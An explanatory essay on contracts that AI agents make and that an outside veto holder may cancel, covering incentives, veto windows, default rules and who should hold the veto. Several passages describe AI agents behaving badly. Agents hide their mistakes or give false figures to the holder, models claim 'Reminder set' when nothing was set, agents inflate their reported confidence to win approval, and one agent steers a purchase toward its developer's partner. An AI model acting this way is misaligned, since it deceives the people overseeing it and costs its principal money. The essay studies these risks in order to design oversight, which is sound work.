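# How the holder of a veto over an AI agent's commitments can fail

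## What a voidable AI commitment is and why it needs a veto holder

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone. It might place orders, book travel or negotiate with suppliers, and much of that work involves making promises. A voidable commitment is a promise that binds as soon as the agent makes it, but that a named person or body, the veto holder, can cancel. The arrangement is meant to let a human undo a bad promise without letting either side back out at will, and how well it works depends on how well the veto holder does the job.

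### Four roles in a flour contract

Take a regional bakery company that buys its supplies through an AI agent. The agent agrees with a flour mill to take 500 tonnes over the next twelve months at €400 a tonne, or €200,000 in all. The mill has to buy its grain on the day of signing. Under the contract, an accountant at an outside firm may cancel the order within thirty days, but only if it exceeds the bakery's needs for the year by more than a tenth. (The contract is invented, and its numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy.)

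The software is the agent. The bakery is the principal, for whom the agent acts. The mill is the counterparty, which receives the promise and relies on it. The accountant is the veto holder. The thirty days are the veto window, and the oversized order is the trigger condition, which must hold before anyone may use the veto.

"Principal" and "agent" are old terms in law and economics. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the standard American definition, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". Kolt also warns that the usual ways of controlling agents (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An AI agent could sign a hundred contracts before anybody reads the first, which is one reason to want a right to cancel them as well as supervision.

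An AI is not a legal person, so the agent cannot owe the mill money. The legal debt for the flour is the bakery's, whatever the agent has agreed to. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* deals with the same obstacle in promises made to AIs. A laboratory that wants to promise its AIs a reward cannot contract with them, so it would sign contracts with a list of people instead.

### Void and voidable agreements

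Lawyers distinguish two kinds of defective agreement, void and voidable. A void agreement, such as a contract to commit a crime, has no legal effect from the start, so nobody needs to cancel it and later approval can't make it valid. A voidable agreement is valid, and both sides must perform it, until someone with the power to cancel it does so. A sixteen-year-old who buys a motorbike on credit typically has that power, and so does a seller who signed under threat. They lose it if they affirm the deal after the buyer comes of age or the threat ends, or if they wait too long to cancel.

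So a voidable agreement stays in force unless someone cancels it. That suits the mill, which can act on the order at once, but somebody has to stay reachable, competent and honest for thirty days. Contract law usually gives the power to cancel to the party who needs protection, such as the teenager or the frightened seller. In the flour contract, an outsider holds that power, and only because the bakery and the mill wrote it into their agreement.

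### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it even after doing so becomes inconvenient. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an agent's ability to commit as the extent to which it can get others to share its own prediction of what it will do. A commitment mechanism is a visible way for an agent to restrict its own options, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. Leskelä cites the standard view in international relations that nations struggle to avoid wars they would all rather not fight, mainly because they lack a mechanism that reliably binds them to a peace agreement.

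The mill's stakes are smaller and easier to calculate. Grain, milling and delivery cost it €190,000, so it earns €10,000 if the order stands. If the order falls through after the mill has bought its grain, and the price of flour has meanwhile dropped to €340 a tonne, the mill sells the same flour for €170,000 and loses €20,000. If *q* is the probability that the order stands, the mill comes out ahead on average when 10,000 × *q* is greater than 20,000 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above two thirds.

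If the price has an even chance of dropping that far, and the bakery can cancel whenever that happens, then *q* is one half, the mill expects to lose €5,000, and it refuses the deal. If only the accountant can cancel, and the mill expects that to happen one time in twenty, it expects to earn €8,500 even if every cancellation comes at the low price. Credibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a promise with an exit can still be worth relying on, provided the exit is narrow and the party who made the promise does not control it.

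### Dai's objection

With an AI agent, the party who made the promise normally can back out of it, and safety researchers want it that way. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down willingly when someone presses its shutdown button, and it neither stops people from pressing the button nor tries to get it pressed. Any sub-agents it creates must be corrigible too. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, say more broadly that a corrigible agent follows a human overseer's instructions and does not improperly influence the overseer. A fully corrigible agent would therefore drop the flour order if the bakery told it to.

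One hope for advanced AI is that AI systems will cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent to each other. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to online forums on AI safety, argued that if humans keep ultimate control of the resources and can override any commitment an AI makes, no AI can trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user. Even if the mill's software inspected every line of the bakery agent's code and correctly concluded that the agent obeys the bakery, the mill would still need to know whether the bakery is honest, just as mills did before there were AI agents.

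Dai raised the point again in a comment on *April 15, 2040*, a short story in which a taxpayer's AI assistant recommends a deal with the tax authority. Taxpayers will stop committing fraud, the authority will not prosecute past fraud, and the deal takes effect once 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket have signed. The taxpayer cannot sign and then cheat, because the assistant must commit never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to". Dai commented that even an assistant that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to sign.

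The taxpayer then tries a second dodge, letting this assistant sign but hiring a different one to do the taxes. This fails only because the signature comes with a copy of the year's tax return. An agent's unbreakable promise is worth little if the principal can replace the agent, so any workable scheme has to bind the principal too.

### The replies

In the discussion under *April 15, 2040*, one commenter was "very nervous" about making an exception to an assistant's corrigibility and suggested two devices that leave it mostly intact. The first is escrow, in which a simple mechanism that nobody controls holds the resources and releases them when certain conditions are met. The bakery's agent could deposit the €200,000, to be released to the mill on delivery. The second is to allow binding commitments only for the instant of a single action, such as a purchase. Both are sensible for buying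 a pallet of flour. But escrow ties up a year's money in advance and cannot secure a promise to refrain from something, and momentary commitments cannot cover a year's supply. The next question in the thread was a fair one, whether such devices would be enough to stay competitive.

Another commenter proposed an AI that is corrigible unless its user orders it to break the law, but noted that this would give a great deal of power to whoever writes the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* explores a version for states, in which agents follow their principals' instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* gives a reason to want such agents. States and companies act only through their agents, so agreements between them are in serious trouble if those agents ignore the law.

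In the earlier exchange, a reply to Dai argued that AI poses no special problem, because making binding agreements and delegating to an AI are separate tasks. If some mechanism can bind people, it can bind the person, who can then delegate to an AI that stays corrigible. This is close to a complete answer for the bakery. It signs an ordinary contract, its agent stays obedient, and if it orders the agent to walk away, the mill sues. The answer gets weaker as courts get weaker. Leskelä is concerned with a world in which no outside rule of law can be strongly enforced over all the AI systems involved, and that world lacks the binding mechanism the reply depends on. Even where courts work well, the reply doesn't explain how the bakery can get out of a promise that was a mistake from the beginning.

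Another comment on the story suggested keeping the AI corrigible but requiring every human party to the agreement to consent to an override, reasoning that corrigibility matters mainly for correcting catastrophic errors. Requiring everyone's consent works for errors that hurt everyone. But suppose the bakery's agent counted a closed shop and ordered 200 tonnes too many. The mill gains a larger sale from the error, so it has good reason to withhold its consent.

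The idea of a veto holder comes directly from the remaining reply, which concerned a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. Such a system cannot be corrigible by either of them, which the commenter found a bit scary, so the commenter proposed making it corrigible by a judiciary. The judiciary could be slow and expensive, since it would not have to do the enforcing. The commenter left open how to construct it and remarked that the same questions come up there. Leskelä's arbitrator is a similar idea. It is a very capable system that several AIs build together, so that none of them can secretly bias it, and it checks beforehand whether each one's commitments are sincere. Leskelä expects this to come at substantial cost. A veto holder would only have to cancel a promise afterwards if it turns out to meet the trigger condition.

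Giving a third party the veto therefore only partly answers Dai's objection. The mill no longer has to trust the bakery not to back out, but both must now trust the accountant.

### Promises that nobody can undo

One could avoid that dependence by letting agents make irrevocable promises. The first drawback is that nobody could undo a mistaken promise, even if everyone involved agreed that it was a mistake. If the bakery needs 300 tonnes of flour and its agent has irrevocably bought 500, the company pays €80,000 for flour it cannot use.

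The second problem is extortion. Leskelä points out that credible commitments make threats more effective as well as agreements more stable. Suppose the mill is the bakery's only source of flour in the week before Christmas. Withholding a delivery would cost the bakery €50,000 and the mill €10,000, and the mill's own AI agent demands an extra €20,000 to deliver. Ordinarily the bakery can refuse, because the mill would then do better to deliver than to lose €10,000. But if the mill's agent has visibly and irrevocably committed to withhold the flour unless it gets the money, refusing no longer gets the flour delivered, so the bakery pays €20,000 to save €50,000. If the bakery's agent has also irrevocably committed never to pay, the two firms lose €60,000 between them and neither can stop it.

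A veto holder with power over the mill's commitments could cancel the threat, and a bakery that expected this would have less reason to pay. This depends on the terms covering threats and on the holder being willing to act. The veto also makes honest promises slightly less valuable. In the earlier arithmetic, a one-in-twenty chance of cancellation reduced the mill's expected earnings by €1,500.

### Missed and wrongful vetoes

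A veto holder can fail in two ways. A missed veto is one that the holder should have used but did not. For example, the order is 200 tonnes too large, the accountant does not cancel it within the thirty days, and the bakery bears the loss. A wrongful veto is one that the holder uses although the trigger condition was not met. Suppose the bakery needs all 500 tonnes, but the price drops to €340 and the accountant cancels anyway. The bakery then buys the same flour for €30,000 less, and the mill is €30,000 worse off than if the order had stood. A dishonest bakery would therefore gain roughly €30,000 from having the accountant on its side.

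Several kinds of failure can produce either result. The holder can be bribed, or coerced with threats. The holder can also be captured, which means their judgment lastingly favours one party, with or without a payment. In collusion, the holder secretly works with the agent or its principal at the expense of someone who relies on the holder. Holders can also lose the cryptographic key with which they sign a cancellation, or go out of business. The default rule determines what happens to the commitment when the holder is silent or gone. Finally, honest people can disagree about whether the trigger condition was met.

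| Failure | Missed veto | Wrongful veto |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery or capture | The mill pays the accountant to let an oversized order stand, or years of friendly dealings have the same effect | A rival mill pays the accountant to cancel a sound order |
| Coercion | Someone threatens the accountant with a ruinous lawsuit for cancelling | Someone makes the same threat for not cancelling |
| Collusion | The accountant helps the agent hide its ordering error from the bakery | The bakery wants cheaper flour, and the accountant agrees to find the order too large |
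| Loss of keys or institution | The accountant's firm closes or loses its key, and the window runs out | A thief uses the key, or the default rule cancels a sound order because nobody answered |
| Disputed conditions | The accountant cannot decide whether a planned new shop counts towards the year's needs, and waits too long | The accountant leaves the new shop out and cancels an order that was within the limit |

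The agent alone can cause both missed and wrongful vetoes. It can cause a missed veto by hiding its mistakes from the accountant, or a wrongful one by giving the accountant false figures to escape an outdated bargain. The conditions for corrigibility forbid an agent from blocking its off-switch or getting it pressed, and a veto needs the same two rules.

Missed vetoes are harder to detect than wrongful cancellations. When the accountant cancels an order, the mill can demand the reason and contest the cancellation. If thirty days pass without a veto, however, the bakery can't tell whether the order was sound or the accountant took money, gave in to a threat or lost the key.

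## Writing the terms of the veto

Before drafting a veto, it is worth checking that there is a commitment to cancel, because a language model can write that it has placed an order without having placed one. If the commitment is real, the terms have to specify what the veto may undo, how long the holder has to use it, whether the other side starts work in the meantime, and what happens if the holder never answers.

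### Promises with nothing behind them

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by six terms. A debtor owes a creditor some action once a trigger occurs, within a set time, unless something releases the debtor. In the flour contract, for twelve months, the bakery must pay the mill €400 a tonne once the flour arrives, unless the accountant cancels. The veto is therefore a release clause that an outsider controls.

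A commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. The standard example is a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow but will not run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues also count as empty false claims, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists, and unanchored promises, where the agent has the right tool but never calls it. An agent can't commit other people unless it has a way to delegate to them, so a purchasing agent makes an empty promise if it assures a supplier that the veto holder will not object.

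The researchers gave models 293 requests, such as to remember an allergy or report when a software build finishes. One setup had no tools and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. Three more added a scheduler, a memory and a way to hand tasks to human staff, respectively. With no tools and no information about their runtime, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty promises in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%.

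GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. The automated checker also flags too much, and the small models' failure rate could be as low as 31.5% if every disagreement with human labellers was a false alarm. Neither figure estimates how often a procurement agent would fail, because the promises were about reminders rather than purchase orders. Better tools reduced the problem but did not remove it, which is the more useful result for a contract. With a scheduler available, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%, but 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call still came without one. Telling the models about their runtime did not change that, and rewriting faulty replies only made those replies more honest.

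The terms should therefore not treat the agent's word as the commitment. They can define an order as existing once the principal's purchasing system issues an order number and the supplier confirms it, and start the veto window at that confirmation. Otherwise the window might close before there is an order.

### A larger contract

The flour mill could resell its flour at a discount, but many suppliers have no such fallback. The example from here on is a harder case, also invented. A manufacturer's AI agent orders $10 million of custom parts, and the supplier must first spend $2 million on tooling that is useless for any other customer. The supplier nets $1 million if the order stands and loses the $2 million if the veto holder voids it.

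Let *v* be the supplier's estimate of the probability that the holder voids the order. In millions of dollars, the supplier expects to earn (1 − *v*) × 1 − *v* × 2, or 1 − 3*v*. It accepts only if this is above zero, so *v* must be below one third. This matches the mill's requirement that the order stand with a probability above two thirds, because each seller could lose twice what it could gain. A supplier with a thinner margin would tolerate much less risk of a veto. If it netted only $200,000, it would refuse once *v* reached one in eleven.

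There is a 5% chance that the order is harmful, say because the agent worked from an outdated drawing and the parts will cause a recall. A harmful order costs the principal $8 million if it stands, so the expected loss without a veto is $0.4 million. Any veto costs the supplier $3 million in lost profit and tooling. The two firms together still gain from a correct veto because it saves the principal $8 million, but a wrongful veto prevents no harm that would offset the supplier's loss.

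### What the veto may undo

Cancelling an obligation may not undo its consequences. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: without outside effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover from, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A purchase order fails the last test as soon as the supplier reads it. After that, a veto can at best achieve compensation, which the paper defines as reaching an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost. For the parts order, that cost is up to $2 million of tooling, and the contract should specify who pays it.

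Some of what the agent does before the veto window closes can't be undone or compensated for. If it sends the supplier confidential drawings, the supplier will still have seen them after a veto. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command, and asking for more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. Here that would mean waiting until the window has closed to send any drawing the supplier doesn't need for the tooling.

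Undoing an action can also destroy work done after it. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they erased a colleague's later edits in every trial. By the fourth week of the parts order, the supplier may have hired a subcontractor and the agent may have booked freight. The terms should specify, before signing, whether cancelling the order also cancels those arrangements, because people classify actions differently. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI help, only 75 matched.

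If the principal refunded the full tooling cost after a veto, the supplier would accept any *v* below one. But Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn of moral hazard, because users have less reason to watch their agents if undoing the agents' actions is cheap. They suggest insurance terms such as deductibles and co-payments. Splitting the tooling cost equally would work like a co-payment. The supplier would then lose $1 million from a veto and accept any *v* below one half, while the principal would still gain $7 million from a correct veto. A principal hoping for a wrongful veto would have to pay $1 million for it.

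### How long the window stays open

European consumer law has long used cancellation windows. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Posner, 2011) models the choice as a trade-off between letting buyers learn about the goods and protecting sellers from the goods' loss of value. *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (Eidenmüller, 2011) adds that a window is of little use if the buyer learns nothing during it. Clients often cannot judge a lawyer's work even afterwards, so a fortnight to reconsider does not help them much. Similarly, if a flaw in the parts only shows after a year of use, extending the window from 30 days to 90 just adds risk for the supplier.

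Suppose that engineers checking the order find most faults within a month. Suppose also that wrongful vetoes build up at one order in a hundred every ten days, because prices move and the temptation to cancel grows. The supplier buys its tooling at once and bears the whole loss.

| Veto window | Harmful orders caught | Wrongful vetoes, as a share of all orders | *v* | Supplier's expected profit | Principal's expected loss from harmful orders |
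|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0% | 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| 10 days | 40% | 1% | 3% | $910,000 | $240,000 |
| 30 days | 80% | 3% | 7% | $790,000 | $80,000 |
| 90 days | 90% | 9% | 13.5% | $595,000 | $40,000 |

Every shortening of the window helps the supplier and hurts the principal, but not by equal amounts. Cutting it from 90 days to 30 gives the supplier $195,000 and costs the principal $40,000. Cutting it again to 10 days gives the supplier $120,000 and costs the principal $160,000. The 90-day window is worse for the two firms together than no veto at all, and the supplier with the thinner margin would refuse it. (The table leaves out whatever the principal gains or loses when the holder cancels a sound order.)

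Eidenmüller would let consumers who buy at a distance choose between a contract with a right to withdraw and a slightly cheaper one without it, so that the difference in price works like an insurance premium. A supplier could likewise charge extra for a contract with a veto. A 30-day veto costs the supplier $210,000 on average and saves the principal $320,000, so any surcharge between those figures leaves both better off. Eidenmüller generally opposes withdrawal rights for businesses, because they are better informed than consumers and harder to pressure, but makes an exception for optional ones. The argument against giving businesses these rights is weaker when an AI agent signs before any employee has read the order.

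### Whether performance waits

The supplier could hold off on tooling until the window closes. A veto would then cost it only the profit it hoped for, so it would accept at any value of *v*. With a 30-day window, waiting saves an average of $140,000 (7% of $2 million), so it is worthwhile only if a month's delay costs the two firms less than that. A factory idle for lack of parts would easily cost more. For steps that nobody can compensate, such as handing over the drawings, the veto may offer protection only if the firms wait.

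The terms can compromise between starting work at once and waiting until the veto period ends. British ministers make most of their detailed rules under the negative procedure, in which a rule becomes law without a vote but either House of Parliament can annul it, usually within 40 days. By convention, the rule does not take effect for at least the first 21 days, according to UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure*. The supplier could likewise spend the first three weeks on cheap design work and order the steel afterwards, so that an early veto would cost much less than a late one.

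The terms can also let the holder close the window early by declaring no objection. That helps the supplier, as long as the declaration is final and the holder has looked at the order.

### What silence means

The default rule determines what happens to an order if the holder stays silent until the window runs out. The rule can make the commitment binding on silence, so that the order stands, or make it lapse on silence, so that the order stands only if the holder has approved it. A voidable commitment, as the first section defined it, is binding on silence, and so is a contract with a consumer right of withdrawal. The law also has many examples of commitments that lapse on silence.

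Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, in LawEuro's translation, a contract that an agent makes in another person's name without authority needs that person's ratification. The other party can demand an answer, and two weeks' silence after the demand counts as refusal. The code applies the same rule to minors' contracts. Britain has a similar default for urgent rules, which can take effect immediately but usually lapse unless Parliament approves them within 28 or 40 days, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

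For the parts order, the default rule and the start of work combine as follows.

| | Supplier starts at once | Supplier waits |
|---|---|---|
| Binding on silence | The principal bears any harm that the holder failed to stop | The principal bears the same harm, and both firms bear the delay |
| Lapse on silence | The supplier loses its tooling whenever the holder fails to answer | The supplier loses its expected profit, and the principal may lose parts it needs |

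As an example of the first column, take the 30-day window and suppose the holder fails to answer one order in ten, sound or not. If silence binds, the supplier expects to earn $811,000 and the principal expects to lose $112,000 from harmful orders. If silence cancels, those figures fall to $511,000 and $72,000. Lapse on silence costs the supplier $300,000 and saves the principal only $40,000, because nearly all the orders it cancels are sound. With a 5% chance of harm, the two firms together would gain from it only if a harmful order cost more than $60 million, or more than $20 million if the supplier had delayed its tooling.

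If silence makes a commitment binding, the veto can also fall out of use, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, the House of Commons last annulled a rule in 1979. Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said in 2016 that the two Houses had rejected 17 of the 170,000 statutory instruments made since 1950, a figure that Hodder Education Magazines' *the dangers of delegated legislation* calls astonishing. Perhaps nearly all of the instruments were sound, but members of Parliament who object to one also depend on the government to find time for a debate, and after a debate in committee the government need not allow a vote in the chamber. A veto holder should be able to cancel a commitment without needing anything from the principal.

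Consumers rarely use their right to withdraw either, at least with doorstep sales, where Eidenmüller puts the rate at 2% to 5%. Most of those purchases may have been sensible, though people also talk themselves into liking what they have bought. Eidenmüller rejects the idea of making contracts lapse unless the buyer confirms them, because most buyers would go to the trouble of confirming anyway, and others would use the goods for a while and then let the contract lapse.

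Compulsory approval can also become a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people take more care over a few large decisions than over many small ones. A holder who approves three $10 million orders a year is in a better position than one who approves thirty purchases a day.

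The default rule also determines which failures are easy to hide. If an order becomes binding when the holder doesn't respond, missed vetoes are the harder failures to detect, as in the flour contract. If the order is cancelled instead, a principal who wants to escape a sound one only needs the holder to miss the deadline, which looks like an accident.

For most purchases, the better default is that the order becomes binding if the veto holder stays silent. The order should lapse instead in the few cases where the possible harm is many times what a cancellation would cost. Those are also the orders for which it makes most sense to wait for an answer before starting work, since a lapse then wastes no tooling. The supplier can be given the right, found in German law, to demand an answer, so that it isn't left waiting indefinitely. Whichever rule the parties choose, they should write separate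 terms for a late holder, who may still answer a reminder, and for one that no longer exists and needs a successor.

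## Choosing the veto holder

A third party with a veto makes a promise more credible only if they have their own reasons to refuse when the principal wants to break it, and the other side can see those reasons. The supplier of the $10 million parts order could not tell from the veto's terms alone how reliable the promise is, because that depends on what the holder would do in that situation.

### Handing the decision to someone else

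The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that a player can gain by handing a decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company can make a more convincing threat to go to court than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Schelling also gave a numerical example in which the first player chooses left or right, and the second player sees the choice and answers up or down. An outsider gets a payoff too but initially has no say.

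| | First player chooses left | First player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is up | First 3, second 5, outsider 2 | First 2, second 0, outsider 1 |
| Answer is down | First 4, second 0, outsider 1 | First 5, second 1, outsider 0 |

If the second player decides for herself, she answers left with up and right with down. The first player therefore chooses right, and the second player gets 1. The outsider does better from up in both cases, so if the second player permanently hands the decision to the outsider, the first player expects up and chooses left. The second player then gets 5, or 3 if she has to pay the outsider's 2 herself.

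An accountant can do the same for the parts order. When prices drop, the principal wants to cancel, but the accountant gains nothing from cheaper parts.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had already noted a weakness in such arrangements. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. The bet is meant to hold the seller to $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has then mostly moved the bargaining to the third party. It holds better if the third party is hard to reach, or is an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A veto holder has to stay reachable, so it must rely on a reputation for never renegotiating.

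### What the supplier can see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract with a delegate can bind the principal if outsiders can't see it. He found that it can't under two standard assumptions: everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and delegate, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. If the supplier can't see the accountant's contract, changing it doesn't affect what the supplier does, so the principal may as well write whichever version suits it best. The supplier expects this and ignores any assurances about the contract.

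Katz adds that these assumptions typically fail. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate a delegate or share risk can also commit the delegate. For example, an accountancy firm might charge every client a flat fee and dismiss anyone who takes side payments. These rules make the firm's refusals more believable, even though it did not adopt them for this supplier's benefit.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, suggests that a principal with an honest holder won't get better terms than one with a pliable holder if the supplier can't tell the two apart. In Li's model, principals differ in how tempted they are to break a contract, and only they know how much. They all get the payoff that the most tempted one would get if everyone knew how tempted it was. In one application, to procurement, a government agency that faces heavy penalties for not paying gets no benefit from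 them if the supplier can't see them.

Li concludes that disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. In Li's model, for example, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its credit-rating band. A supplier should therefore ask for a minimum it can check, such as a deposit that the holder forfeits for a wrongful veto. The model applies only loosely to veto holders, because its principals decide for themselves whether to honour a contract and do so only once. Earlier work that Li cites found that private information does shape the contract when dealings are repeated, so a principal with a record of sound orders over several years may do better.

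### Renegotiation after signing

Publishing the holder's contract is not enough if the principal and the holder can replace it the next day. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not typically stop parties from agreeing to cancel one contract and sign another, so a clause that forbids changes is weak if only the principal and the holder have signed it. The supplier should sign the contract too, so that any change needs its consent. The principal and the holder could still make a secret deal. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) found that when parties can secretly renegotiate a public contract, whether it commits them depends on details of the game, such as how each side's actions affect the other.

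*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. The contract commits the firm to high output if the competitor enters. Once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both gain from producing less, so they rewrite the contract. If everyone knows the same facts, the competitor foresees this and enters anyway. The commitment can survive if the firm or the workers have private information, because they may then be unable to agree on a cut in output that would benefit both.

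*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows how ignorance can have this effect. A responder gets 3 from accepting a generous offer, 1 from accepting a mean one and nothing from refusing a mean one. Normally the other side makes the mean offer, because she will accept 1 rather than get nothing. Suppose she first signs a contract with a third party, who charges her a fee that is 1 lower if she refuses. Refusing a mean offer now leaves her no worse off than accepting it, so she can credibly threaten to refuse. If a mean offer arrives, she and the third party would both gain from a new contract under which she accepts. But the third party can't see the offer. He suspects that it was generous and that she only wants a lower fee, so he rejects the new contract.

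This result is of limited use for a veto, because a third party with no information can't judge whether the order was faulty. The holder needs to see the drawings and the stock records, but doesn't need to know the current price of parts elsewhere. A holder who doesn't know how much the principal would gain from cancelling may turn down a payment that would have benefited them both. But withholding the price gives little protection when anyone can look it up.

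### How firm the promise is

Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of offering the same parts for $8.5 million after the supplier has paid for its tooling. The principal would then gain $1.5 million by getting out of a sound order. Let *R* be the holder's reservation price, the smallest payment for which the holder would betray the role. If *R* is below $1.5 million, some payment leaves both the principal and the holder better off, and the supplier should expect the order to fall through. If *R* is higher, no such payment exists.

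Harmful orders are 5% of the total. If the holder catches 80% of them, as with the earlier 30-day window, and makes no honest mistakes, correct vetoes come to 4% of all orders. If the holder can be bribed, 40% of the remaining orders fall through as well.

| Who holds the veto | *R* | Probability of a veto | Supplier's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | $0 | 42.4% | −$272,000 |
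| A weak outsider | $600,000 | 42.4% | −$272,000 |
| A strong outsider | $2 million | 4% | $880,000 |

The weak outsider protects the supplier no better than a principal who holds the veto, even if its contract is identical to the other outsider's. A commitment is only as firm as the holder's reasons not to void it after the principal has made its best offer. The supplier would lose $3 million from a wrongful veto, so it could outbid the principal, but it would be paying for something the contract already promised.

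A cancellation fee can make up for a weak holder. If the principal owes the supplier a fee *F* after any veto, the principal benefits from a wrongful veto only if its gain from escaping is greater than *R* + *F*. With a fee of $1 million, the equal split of the tooling cost described earlier, *R* + *F* is $1.6 million for the weak outsider. That is more than the principal stands to gain, so even the weak outsider is enough. The supplier's expected profit rises to $920,000.

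### Leaving the veto with the principal

The argument for leaving the veto with the principal is that the principal bears the harm. A faulty order costs it $8 million, far more than any accountant would lose by failing to catch the error. The principal also knows its own needs, charges no fee for its judgment and is hard for a supplier to bribe.

If the cancellation fee is large enough, nobody has to decide whether the trigger condition was met. With a $2 million fee, the principal would pay to avoid a recall but not to save $1.5 million on the price. With a $3 million fee, the supplier does not care whether the order stands. There is little reason to hire an outsider when both sides can estimate the supplier's loss and the money is in escrow.

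The supplier answers that the principal also gains from escaping the commitment, sometimes by more than the fee. If the rival's price falls to $7.5 million, a $2 million fee is no longer enough to keep the principal in the deal. Some losses are also hard to price, such as those from a broken promise to keep a design secret.

The problem is stark when there is no fee. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for commerce between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A client locks up its payment, a provider delivers the work, and an evaluator alone decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. The draft allows the client to be the evaluator. A participant in the proposal's forum discussion pointed out that such a client can reject honest work and take the refund, and the provider has no recourse.

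The principal may also know less about the order than it thinks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the purchasing agent writes the summary that a manager reads before deciding whether to veto the order, the agent has much of the real authority. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who relies on an agent's reported confidence. If the user delegates only when that confidence is high, every strategic agent reports high confidence in the final period. The veto holder therefore needs records that the agent did not write.

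### The other candidates

The agent's developer can inspect its logs and act quickly, but knows little about the factory and has its own commercial interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A developer could also use a veto to serve its commercial interests. Governments can put pressure on the developer too, as in the US government's dispute with Anthropic.

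An independent professional, such as an accountant or engineer, has a licence and other clients to lose, but the way the two firms pay this person can still bias the decision. The sample code for *ERC-8183* can give the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work. At 1%, the holder of a veto over the parts order would earn $100,000 for letting it stand and nothing for cancelling it. If both firms pay a flat fee in advance instead, the holder earns the same either way.

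One developer in the forum discussion draws evaluators at random from a pool of people who have put down a deposit, so that the client can't pick a friendly one. The principal and supplier could also draw an accountant at random from a list both have approved.

A panel is harder to win over than one person, since the principal has to persuade a majority. Schelling mentions cheques that need several signatures as a simple form of delegation. But a panel's members have to find time to meet, and they may still disagree when the time for a veto runs out.

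In most countries, a court is the hardest candidate to bribe, but also the slowest. It has to wait for someone to bring a case, and then it relies on the evidence the parties submit. A court is therefore better suited to settling disputes about a veto than to holding one.

Another AI system could read every document within seconds. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion described a test in which three AI models checked a piece of work. Two confirmed it and one found too little evidence, so the evaluator rejected the work. The test shows that the method can run, but it doesn't measure how often the method gives the right answer.

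The system's training rewards also matter. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that earn rewards both for stating their confidence accurately and for getting approval to act. Suppose approval requires 90% confidence and the true figure is 70%. Under the paper's scoring rule, the penalty for reporting 90% is the square of the gap, or 0.04. For a task worth 1, the agent does better by exaggerating if the weight on approval is more than 4% of the weight on accuracy. Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate system report the confidence and rewarding it only for accuracy. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but the separate system must have as much information as the agent, and even small errors let some bad actions through.

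A buyer can't easily check whose interests an AI veto holder serves, either. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) notes that a system run by a platform may serve the platform's interests, and that certifying its loyalty is an open problem. Riedl and Desai point out that software doesn't face the fines or even prison that human agents face for misbehaving. The firms would have to sue the operator.

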